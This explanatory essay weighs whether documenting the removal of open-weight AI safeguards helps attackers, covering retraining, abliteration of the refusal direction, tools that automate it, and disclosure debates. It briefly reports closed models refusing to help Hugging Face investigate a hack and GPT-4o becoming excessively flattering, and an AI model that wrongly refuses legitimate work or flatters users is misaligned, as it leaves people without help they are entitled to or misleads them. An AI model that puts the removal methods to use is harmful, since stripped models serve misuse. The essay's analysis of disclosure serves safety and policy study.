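# Does documenting how easily AI safeguards are removed help attackers?

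## What is disclosed, and why can the weakness not be patched?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies publish the weights of some of their language models, and OpenAI resumed doing so in August 2025 with two models named gpt-oss. Other developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet.

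Developers of open-weight and closed models train them to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has an open-weight model's file can undo that training, often cheaply. Academics, companies and government bodies have written about this for several years in papers, safety reports and release documentation. Some people worry that attackers learn something from each account. Others think attackers already know, and that silence would mostly mislead people who build products on these models or write rules for them.

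Companies have good reasons to publish weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list several: outsiders can audit the model, researchers with little money can build on it, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and engineers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. They also point out that a company can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw weights once they are published.

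The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, based on evidence up to December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months.

### What safety fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

A language model is first pretrained, a long stage in which it learns from trillions of fragments of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model acquires most of its core knowledge during pretraining, and that developers find this knowledge hard to remove afterwards. Safety fine-tuning comes late in training and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, usually without erasing what it knows. For example, a model that understands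 chemistry well will still understand it after learning to decline questions about explosives.

Researchers have not fully settled why refusals are so easy to remove. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) mentions one proposed explanation, that safety interventions obscure harmful capabilities but leave the underlying information in place. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, similarly distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its disposition, which is what it will agree to do and what safety fine-tuning changes.

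A hosted model has more protection than one with open weights because its operator can filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for abuse and cut customers off. A developer can ship filters with open weights, but the user decides whether to run them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such external safeguards as trivial to disable. The remaining protection is the model's own tendency to refuse, which the developer created by adjusting the weights. Anyone who has the file can adjust the same weights without a key or permission from the developer.

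Safeguard removal means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses requests. There are two main kinds. Retraining trains the model further until it complies with requests it used to decline. Abliteration cancels the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity, without retraining. Researchers reported in a 2024 paper that this pattern largely determines whether many chat models refuse. If someone uploads the modified model, other people can download it and do none of the work themselves.

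According to *Guardrails Under Test*, abliteration is uncertain on the very largest models and often degrades their performance. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This seems right about who can remove the safeguards, but other people could still use the stripped model. As *Guardrails Under Test* points out, one party with enough hardware could run it as a hosted service and open it to anyone with an account.

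The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to an official view on how easily safeguards can be removed. More than 100 experts helped to produce it, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues state that open weights cannot be recalled after release, that their safeguards are "easier to remove" than those on closed models, and that people can use them without being monitored. They make only this comparison and give no price or success rate for removing safeguards. They concede that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so, and are concerned mainly about highly motivated malicious actors.

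*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says people can remove safeguards on open weights "quickly and cheaply". Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them onerous.

### What "documenting" can mean

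None of those statements documenting the weakness would enable a reader to exploit it, but other documents would. A disclosure's level of detail, meaning how much it gives away, ranges from almost nothing to the finished product. The examples of the lower levels here are invented.

- The bare fact that removal is possible: "Anyone who downloads this model can remove its refusals."
- The cost: "Two of our engineers removed the refusals in an afternoon, for less than the price of a laptop."
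- The class of method: "They did it by retraining, and we have not tested abliteration."
- The full procedure, with everything that a competent reader would need to repeat the work.
- A working tool, which does the job for a user who understands none of it, or a modified model, on which someone has already done the job.

The steps differ in how much they help an attacker. Someone who reads the three invented lines knows more about the model but can do little to it that they couldn't do before, except perhaps search more efficiently. A reader with some skill can act on the full procedure, and a reader who has a tool or a modified model needs hardly any skill.

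Actual disclosures vary across this range. Bengio and colleagues state the bare fact and name fine-tuning as one route. The UK AI Security Institute adds roughly how long removal takes. A developer can also be specific about some details and vague about others. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025 when the company released gpt-oss, describes a worst-case fine-tuning test. OpenAI trained its own model for harm in biology and cybersecurity to measure what an attacker could get out of it. The company disclosed the class of method and reported that the altered model still performed below OpenAI o3, one of its closed models. Academic papers often give the full procedure so that other researchers can reproduce the result.

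Much of the dispute about disclosure comes from people having different levels of disclosure in mind. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, favours more openness about whether removing safeguards works, but much less about the models that result. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026) describes the group's test of more than 130 models, in which the abliterated ones failed every time. The group published that finding and wants governments and developers to fund more independent testing, but it also wants public repositories to prohibit modified models.

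Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public repository of models, welcomed Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark but objected that some of its recommendations are incompatible with open research. He also told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". When OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face's servers, advanced closed models mistook the company's investigation for an attack and refused to help, so the company turned to Chinese open-weight models. The two sides disagree about what repositories should host and what follows from the finding, but neither argues that Tech Against Terrorism should have withheld it.

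Casper and colleagues call for openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. That is much more disclosure than a warning in a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model at release. Someone who supports mandatory warnings could consistently oppose publishing full procedures, and arguing about "transparency" in general will not show where that person and Casper and colleagues disagree.

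### Who discloses and who reads

Developers know their own models best but have disclosed the least. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported tests of adversarial fine-tuning before release. Z.AI has co-written a framework that acknowledges safeguard removal as a general risk but does not report how any particular model fared.

Government institutes fill part of the gap. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026. They tested the version that Moonshot was serving, with its safety training intact, and found that its guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, nobody outside the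 company can say what the model would do with those guardrails removed. No major laboratory that publishes open weights has answered that question for its own newest models. Most of what the public knows about removing guardrails therefore comes from academic researchers and outside evaluators such as Tech Against Terrorism.

The readers are just as mixed. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that build services on a downloaded model, need to know how far they can rely on its refusals, especially because ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken them, as Tse and colleagues note. Regulators want to know what a release makes possible. Other researchers want to check the finding or build a defence.

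Real attackers also read what is published. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. There is less evidence of use by terrorists. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it examined, apart from one extremist chatbot. An author who publishes openly cannot choose who reads the work and can only decide how much to disclose.

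### Why coordinated disclosure does not carry over

In software security, people who find a flaw customarily follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the product's maker first and the public only after there has been time to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows ninety days. The custom depends on the maker being able to write a fix and get it to users who want it, so that many machines are no longer vulnerable by the time the details are published.

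Hosted AI models fit this pattern well. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to take it back.

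A developer can publish corrected weights, but as Tse and colleagues observe, an update works only if downstream users adopt it. People who run ordinary software have good reason to install a patch because they are the potential victims, but someone with a vulnerable copy of open weights may be the attacker, who benefits from the flaw and will keep the old file. That file will keep working for as long as anyone stores it.

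Taking the model down from hosting platforms helps somewhat. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can also replace a withdrawn model with a safer one, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. Both measures slow the model's spread without reversing it.

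There is also no good fix to distribute. Developers have tried to fine-tune models so that their refusals resist tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that attackers can undo the current methods in minutes. Its researchers, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, had more success filtering harmful material out of the training data before pretraining. The resulting models resisted adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added afterwards. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* disputes that result, with evidence that a change in how a model's parameters are arranged can easily reproduce the apparent resistance. It concludes that safety measures in pretraining may add little or no resistance of their own. Even if filtering does work, it can't be applied to models that have already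 been trained.

Advance notice still has some uses. A tester who gets access before release can warn the developer while the developer can still delay, release in stages or keep the weights private. After release, a warning gives repositories time to look for modified copies and companies that run the model as a service time to add their own filters. On 8 October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism sent its findings to the companies it named and invited comment. A longer wait might have produced fuller replies, but it could not have repaired the copies people had already downloaded.

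### The two positions

Both sides start from this irreversibility. For those who favour restraint, it also means that nobody can take back the help a publication gives attackers. A published software flaw becomes less useful to attackers as users install the patch, whereas an account of how to remove a model's safeguards stays useful as long as copies of the model exist, and may work on its successors. Many people who might misuse a model lack the skill to do so, and every added detail lowers the skill they need. On this view, an author should disclose as little as possible and not count on a later fix to limit the damage.

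Those who favour disclosure reply that there is no reason to delay publication if no fix is coming. Versions with the safeguards removed already circulate on the same public repositories as the originals, so a determined attacker doesn't need the paper. The people who depend on it are companies choosing a model for their customers and officials deciding which tests to require before release. Without it, they may assume that the refusals they see in a demonstration are a lasting property of the model, and make decisions on that basis that nobody can reverse once the weights are out.

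## How could a published finding help an attacker?

The case for restraint fails if any one of several premises is badly wrong. The first is that some people want to use a model for harm and don't yet have one that won't refuse. The second is that a publication reaches them, directly or through someone else. The third is that it tells them something they can act on and would not have learned otherwise. The fourth is that the altered model lets them do harm they could not have done without it. The fifth is that defenders gain less from the publication than attackers do.

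Much of the vocabulary for this case comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom lists ways this can happen but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of the information. His categories therefore help identify a possible harm but don't establish that it will occur.

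### Where each kind of hazard begins

An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. For open-weight models, the most basic idea hazard is the fact that safeguards can be removed. This hazard is probably weak, because most people who have trained a language model would guess that removal is possible. Pranav Gade, who wrote up one of the early demonstrations in 2023, had been quite sure beforehand that removal would work to some degree, but he didn't know what resources it would take.

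Drawing attention to an especially potent idea, even a public one, creates an attention hazard. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, so pointing out the promising ones shortens the search. This is a good reason to doubt that repeating public information is harmless. Someone who has heard that safeguards can be removed, for example, may not think it worth trying until a paper draws attention to it.

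The bare fact that safeguards can be removed also creates an attention hazard, which grows considerably when the author gives a cost. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed the refusals of the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one graphics processor and less than $200. They used LoRA, a form of retraining that needs little compute, and the altered model refused under 1% of harmful prompts on two tests. Removal has since become cheaper. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, a paper from Microsoft Azure, says abliteration takes minutes on consumer hardware.

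A table ranking models by how well they keep their refusals also helps an attacker choose the weakest one, as well as helping a company choose the sturdiest. Bostrom makes the general point that the better defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. The extra help from a ranking seems small, since an attacker can try several models in turn with little effort.

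Trying to suppress an idea can have the same effect. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a laboratory withdrew a paper on safeguard removal and the withdrawal attracted publicity, more people might well read about the subject than would have read the paper.

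A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A finding about removing safeguards becomes a data hazard when it includes the full procedure. Naming only the class of method is still an idea hazard, but it is more useful to an attacker than the bare fact that safeguards can be removed, because a skilled reader then knows where to look.

Bostrom's remaining category that matters here is the template hazard, in which people learn by imitating an example. He has in mind cases such as a competitor copying a firm's organisation, or someone following a bad role model. The nearest equivalent in this field is a worked demonstration, in which a team describes what it set out to do and what it ended up with. This can serve as a template even if the team leaves out the steps, because a reader still learns how small a team managed it and what success looked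 like. A working tool or a modified model goes beyond all of these categories, since its user doesn't have to learn anything.

Publishing a finding in little detail therefore mainly risks motivating people to remove safeguards, while publishing it in more detail mainly risks giving them the means. A warning in a model card could make someone curious, but they would have to get the means elsewhere. How much the warning matters depends on how easily they could do that.

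### The factors that decide who gains

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) note that one publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to prevent misuse. In their framework, which group gains more depends on whether each would have got the knowledge anyway and whether each can use it. For defenders, it also depends on how many people the disclosure prompts to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

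Counterfactual availability is what attackers could have obtained without a given disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe call it counterfactual possession, and say attackers could discover the knowledge themselves, get it from one another, or read it in someone else's publication.

Ways to remove safeguards look easy to discover independently, at least for people with some training in machine learning. Lermen and colleagues learned that another team had been doing similar work at the same time, without either team knowing about the other. At least two people who commented on their post had already found the same weakness in their own projects. This doesn't show that an extremist with no technical background would have found it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers, because it may do little for them but help less capable ones a lot.

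Attackers probably gain more from sharing modified models than from published findings, since anyone can use a single upload. According to Russinovich, modified versions of essentially every popular open-weight model appear within days of its release. An unskilled person who wants one needs to know where to find it, and is unlikely to learn that from a technical paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe treat the third route differently. Researchers often say their paper makes no difference because another group will soon publish the same thing, or because it adds little to what is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set both arguments aside and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for future papers, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others. It is harder to accept for existing papers, because those from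 2023 and 2024 would still be online even if every researcher stopped publishing such findings tomorrow. A field-wide rule could still cover new methods and new details, and the existing papers don't justify publishing those.

Few would-be misusers read research papers, but a paper can still help them if other people make its findings easier to use. Shevlane and Dafoe expected that a publication without code or tools would often trigger further work that lowers the barriers. Abliteration is a fairly clear example. Researchers studying how models refuse published their finding about the refusal direction, and Russinovich describes how a wider community then turned it into a practical technique and developed variants.

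A published finding most helps people who are capable enough to apply it but not capable enough to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range a "Goldilocks zone". The more detailed the publication, the less skill people need to use it. A new scientific insight helps people who are nearly experts, while code or a finished tool also helps people with very little skill.

For another paper on an old method, the zone looks narrow, because skilled people already know the method or could work it out, and anyone else can download a modified model. The zone would be much wider for a new method that worked where the old ones fail, for instance on the largest models, where abliteration is still uncertain. A finding's age is therefore a poor guide to its danger unless one also considers which models' safeguards it can remove.

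Defenders, though, now gain little from another general warning that safeguards can be removed. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a disclosure tells defenders about a problem they didn't already know about. In 2023 this problem was new to some of them, or at least they didn't discuss it. Lermen and colleagues complained that Meta's paper on Llama 2 described its safety training and testing at length without considering that someone might fine-tune the safety away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since told governments about the problem, and developers can hardly claim not to know about it. A test of a specific new model could still give them new information.

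To assess possible solutions, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is fundamental to the system, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether they can impose a fix centrally. Released weights are hard to protect on all three counts because the harmful knowledge remains in the model even when it refuses requests, and developers can neither see what users do to a downloaded copy nor replace it. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described technical mitigations for open-weight models as still immature.

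The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers can study open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. If a finding about downloaded weights also applies to a hosted model, coordinated disclosure to its operator makes sense, because the operator can act quickly.

### Why software security is an uncertain guide

Much of the argument for publishing comes from computer security, where researchers have long disclosed flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly because they thought people in AI were borrowing that field's conclusions without checking that they applied to AI.

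In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also drew on that field. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate disinformation, and defended publishing it, arguing that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version. One of them objected that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI was taking several months.

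Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often improves security, because patches are quick to write and spread and attackers are fairly likely to find a flaw on their own. These conditions fail in other fields. There is still no vaccine for HIV, so research on how to make a similarly intractable virus would do little to protect people. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

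Their reason mostly concerned social systems. If criminals can fake a chief executive's voice over the phone, the "vulnerability" is people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no one can patch. Safeguard removal is different because the weakness is in a digital file, and digital systems are generally the easiest kind to fix. The analogy with software still fails, but at a later step, because the person who would have to install the fix is often the attacker.

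Safeguard removal also differs from the centrifuge in a way that favours publication, because knowledge of the attack helps people build defences. Russinovich designed his defence against abliteration around published accounts of it. But attackers can also learn from a published defence what they have to get around.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) takes the opposite view of the analogy. It argues from the security community's experience that an active research community with good access makes products more robust, and that neglecting researchers doesn't make them go away. It notes that software companies were once hostile to people who reported flaws, and that this conflict led to the disclosure procedures now in use. It places AI companies at the same hostile stage, because many prohibit or discourage such research in their terms of service, and developers have told some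 researchers to redact findings.

These are strong points about hosted models, whose owners can act on a report. For open-weight models, their strength depends on whether the product is only the released model or also the ones that follow it. Publication can't make a released model more robust, but it might help make the next one more robust, and developers release new models every few months. Whether it does is an empirical question that Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can't settle. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so they don't claim that a net harm to security would settle whether to publish.

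### How many extra attackers?

Simple arithmetic helps to show which of these factors matter most. Suppose that publication changes only how many would-be misusers manage to obtain a model without refusals. Then:

extra attackers = number of would-be misusers × (share who succeed with the publication − share who succeed without it)

The figures here are illustrative. If 90% of 1,000 would-be misusers would succeed anyway and a publication raises this to 92%, it adds 20 successful attackers. If only 30% would have succeeded and the publication raises this to 60%, it adds 300, fifteen times as many, because most of the group would otherwise have failed.

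Publication may also prevent some attacks, for instance by persuading a developer to delay a release or a government to tighten control over dangerous materials. To break even, it must prevent as many attacks as it adds. In the first case, 920 people now succeed, and defenders would have to stop 20, about 2%. In the second case, 600 succeed, and defenders would have to stop 300, or half. It is fairly plausible that better-informed decisions could reduce misuse by 2%, but halving it would take an effective remedy, and the available ones are immature.

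The calculation leaves out the attention hazard, which increases the number of people who try. Suppose that in the first case publicity also brings in 100 newcomers, and 92% of them succeed as well. There would then be 1,012 successful attackers instead of 900. Of the extra 112, 20 come from easier removal and 92 are newcomers who would not otherwise have tried. Defenders would have to stop about 11% of all successful attackers to bring the number back to 900. So where removal is already easy, an author should worry less about the technical detail and more about who hears of the finding and why they might be tempted to use it.

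It also shows why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to think about the whole field. If ten papers each raise the share of 1,000 attackers who succeed by three percentage points, the share goes from 30% to 60%. An author who counts only their own paper's effect would find 30 more successful attackers, although the ten papers together add 300.

Some attackers are more dangerous than others, which a simple count ignores. People who need a paper's help may be less competent than people who don't. If each of the 300 newcomers in the second case does a tenth as much harm as each of the 300 who would have succeeded anyway, defenders have to prevent about 9% of the total harm instead of half. For the worst kinds of misuse, the number of attackers may matter much less than whether the publication helps one particular group that has everything else it needs.

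How much harm each attacker can do also depends on the model. Some readers of the 2023 post on Llama 2 doubted that removing its safeguards mattered much. One argued that the models of the time could only provide information that was already on the internet. Another asked whether an altered model offered much that people couldn't get from an ordinary chatbot by disguising their purpose. Lermen and colleagues replied that hosted models would learn to detect such pretexts, but anyone could still retrain an open model.

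The sceptics had a better case in 2023 than they have now. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that leading closed-model developers have warned that their models may be crossing critical capability thresholds, and open-weight models are not far behind. Greater capability increases both the harm each extra attacker could do and the harm avoided when a well-informed decision prevents one.

### Should a weakness wait for a remedy?

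In the same discussion, on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought it inappropriate to highlight a safety concern without offering a remedy, a standard that would rule out most publication on this subject. This reader had confirmed the weakness privately and had chosen not to post about it for lack of a solution. They strongly downvoted both the Llama 2 post and Gade's companion piece for describing the mechanics extensively, although both posts withheld the exact method. Another reader's team planned to take its results privately to politicians and ask for a law against putting highly dangerous technical information into chatbots' training data.

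One author replied that they had asked a good number of people whether the post added danger. The author was unsure whether anyone could build safety training that withstands retraining, but thought that someone first had to state and show that existing training fails to.

The objection is hard to defend as a general rule, because it would require silence when people can't rely on a fix and most need to choose carefully. A remedy also doesn't have to be technical. Lermen and colleagues proposed that Meta reconsider releasing the weights of its powerful models, a policy that a developer can adopt without any advance in research. And the reader who had kept quiet disclosed the bare fact by explaining why. The objection still applies to publishing the mechanics. A developer or politician doesn't need to know how the safeguards come off to understand that they do, so the lack of a remedy is a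 good reason to give less detail.

Going to politicians privately avoids the attention hazard, but it means asking them to restrict an industry based on evidence nobody else can check. It also leaves out researchers who might find a fix.

The authors predict in their reply that people will start building remedies once someone has shown the weakness, and this did happen. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a series of defences that followed the first demonstrations. Some apply during the original safety training, some during the later fine-tuning, and some after the fine-tuning. Only the first kind can do much for downloaded weights, because an attacker who does the fine-tuning can skip the other two. The survey also describes stealthier attacks designed to evade the defences.

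*TamperBench* counts dozens of proposed defences against tampering and reports a large gap between the resistance claimed for them and the results of independent tests. Defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment of the weights). When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best resist only several hundred steps.

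Demonstrations may also mostly inspire more demonstrations. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) classified 1,162 citations in 16 papers that systematise the field and found 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. In another 21 surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15. These figures cover AI security in general, and the paper doesn't claim that there should be equal numbers of attack and defence papers. A field that is good at finding weaknesses will have many to report. But the figures count against assuming that showing a problem is enough to get it solved.

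In the 2023 discussion, one commenter suggested training models on false information about bombs, so that their answers on dangerous subjects would be full of errors. Russinovich's defence, published in August 2026, has a similar aim. It is based on the assumption that attackers will remove the refusals, and it is meant to make the resulting model untrustworthy by putting critical mistakes in its fluent answers.

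The inventor of the defence tested it on eight models, and seven met his criteria. After an attack, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to hazardous requests contained what his evaluation counted as a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same attack. On one of the models, a persistent attacker could still reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts, and on some of the others for considerably more. These are the inventor's own tests, and the record of earlier defences suggests waiting for independent ones.

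If the results hold up, they partly support the authors' reply, because someone used knowledge of a published attack to build a partial remedy about two years later. They also show that the remedy does little for models already in circulation, because Russinovich's defence fails if an undefended copy of the same model is public. A developer therefore has to apply it before the first release.

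## Was the knowledge already public, and did publishing more of it matter?

The refusal direction is the best available test of these arguments. A small research team published it in April 2024, people outside research began using it, and there are now more than two years of consequences to examine. The researchers had considered beforehand whether publishing would do harm, and their supervisor later explained which part of his answer was wrong.

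### What people could get before April 2024

By then there were two ways to make a capable open-weight model that would not refuse. One was to retrain a chat model, as Lermen and colleagues had done in 2023. The other was to start from a base model, which has gone through pretraining only and has never learned to refuse. Many developers publish one alongside the chat version. Training the base model to follow instructions, without including refusals, produces a helpful assistant with no safeguards to remove.

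People who couldn't remove a model's safeguards themselves could download a model with them already removed. According to *What does abliteration actually cost*, an online post about how well such models perform, unrestricted models have been on Hugging Face since at least 2023. A would-be attacker with no training in machine learning therefore didn't have to wait for anyone to discover the refusal direction. But they couldn't count on finding an unrestricted version of every new model, because somebody had to retrain each one.

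The finding was also partly public. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a study from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, describes work from about the same period in which other researchers found similar internal patterns, including one for harmlessness, and used them to change how often a model refused. When Arditi and colleagues announced the refusal direction, members of one of these teams objected that their own paper and code had already shown much the same thing. Arditi's team added the missing citation, but replied that the earlier code bypassed refusals for a single prompt on a single model, and that their own attempts at something similar had not worked consistently without making models incoherent. A researcher who had published a still earlier attempt, which damaged the model too much to be useful, thought the new result went further than both earlier efforts.

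The quarrel was about credit, but it also bears on whether the knowledge would have become public anyway. If other researchers had come that close, someone would probably have published a working version before long. It is harder to guess whether that version would have been as simple or as well explained.

### From a finding to a paid service

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described the refusal direction in a forum post at the end of April 2024 and in a paper that June, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Across 13 chat models, they found that suppressing this direction largely stopped refusals and that adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. They wanted to understand how models work internally, and refusal was a realistic behaviour to test their methods on. They published the full procedure and a short demonstration in code. They did not believe this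 introduced new risks, because people already widely knew that guardrails could be cheaply removed by retraining.

Some early readers doubted that the technique was useful even for removing refusals. One expected that someone who only wanted to remove refusals, and could use any method, would end up retraining the model. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who supervised the project, answered that retraining can be troublesome and expensive, whereas the technique was quick. He didn't claim that it could do anything retraining couldn't.

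The technique became popular anyway. Hobbyists adapted it and called their version abliteration. According to *What does abliteration actually cost*, one person then packaged the finding as a software library, and another wrote a guide to using it. In 2025, a developer released a tool that automates the process. The process can take as little as a few minutes, and the tool has become increasingly popular since February, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026.

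In the same report, Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, says that removing guardrails used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. He probably overstates how hard it used to be, since hobbyists were already making unrestricted models in 2023. But the tool lets people do this without knowing how to train a model, as those hobbyists had to.

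The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July, more than 6,500 models on the site carried one of three labels that signal missing safeguards. The July figure covers more labels than the May one, so comparing them doesn't show how much the number grew in between. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an academic study of 8,608 repositories on the site, also describes a growing number of modified models.

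Until recently, people needed suitable hardware to use one of the larger modified models. On 31 August 2026, a Palo Alto start-up founded in 2025 launched a hosted model with many of the usual safeguards removed. It is based on GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had released that month. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, calls it the company's latest model, so it was apparently not the first. The company told Wright that its models still won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

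Customers can use the service through a web browser or connect their own software to it. The company had not yet introduced robust identity checks when SC Media summarised a TechCrunch report on the launch. One of its founders argues that people who defend computer systems need to quickly reproduce what attackers do. Some cybersecurity firms agree that such a service is useful for this, while others prefer to fine-tune models themselves.

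The start-up's service is fairly similar to the one *Guardrails Under Test* warned of in July. Wright reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was alarmed that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

A hosted service restores some of the control lost by releasing a model's weights, and a government can regulate a company in Palo Alto more easily than it can regulate a file. But the operator has to be willing to use that control, or someone has to force it to.

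### What the supervisor got wrong

Nanda returned to the question in a later comment, by which time Hugging Face had about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names. He recalled that the team had discussed the risk at the time, and that he had thought publication was clearly fine. His reasoning was that everyone knew retraining was cheap, so anyone who cared enough would do that. Only one person would need to do it for each model, because everyone else could download the result.

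He now says he was wrong, because there was real demand for an easier method. He guesses that people adopted the method because it was simpler than retraining and needed less computing power, which matters a great deal to those who have little, and because others wrote good libraries and tutorials for it. But he still thinks that unrestricted open models would have existed without the paper, and that it made no big difference.

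These two judgements are compatible. Before 2024, a person who wanted an unrestricted model could find one. Since then, many more people have made unrestricted versions of many more models. Nanda was right about what a determined person could do, but he underestimated how many less determined people would remove safeguards once it became convenient. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned about this kind of effect.

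Nanda has an interest in concluding that his project did little harm, although he admitted the mistake without being asked. Arditi seems less sure, and told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether abliterated models belong on Hugging Face.

Nanda is confident that the paper benefited research but unsure about its other benefits. It has more than 400 citations, and he believes it inspired at least some work inside every frontier laboratory. He had also hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. He thinks it probably did, but doesn't know whether that awareness changed anyone's behavior.

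Some of the research it led to was defensive. Young reviews several attempts to train models so that their refusals survive abliteration. According to the developers' own results, one cut the attack's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 53% to 10%, and another reduced attack success by about 95%. Young adds that defences built around the refusal direction may lose their value if attackers turn to methods that don't depend on it, and such methods now exist.

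### What the growth can show

The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face rose about tenfold in roughly two years. This growth shows that readers who saw little use for the technique in 2024 were clearly wrong about what other people would want. It is much weaker evidence that the paper caused the growth, or that the growth made anyone less safe.

The libraries, guides and automated tool account for some of the rise in abliterated models, and perhaps most of it. The paper came out in the first half of 2024, but there were still only about 600 such models at NPR's earlier count, and the tool appeared the following year. NPR's two counts are too far apart in time to show when the number rose fastest.

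The researchers bear some responsibility for the tools because they published the full procedure with working code, which left others little to do except make it convenient. If they had published the finding about refusal without showing how to alter a model's weights, a skilled reader would still have worked out the method, though probably later and with more effort. The people who packaged the technique made their own decisions, and they can't justify automating it by saying the procedure was already public, because automation made it available to people who could never have used the paper.

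The total number of open-weight models also grew over the same period. If there are ten times as many models and people alter the same share of them, the number of modified models will rise tenfold even if removal becomes no easier. The counts alone don't show whether this share rose. A more informative measure would be how many of each year's important open-weight models acquired a public unrestricted version, and how soon after release.

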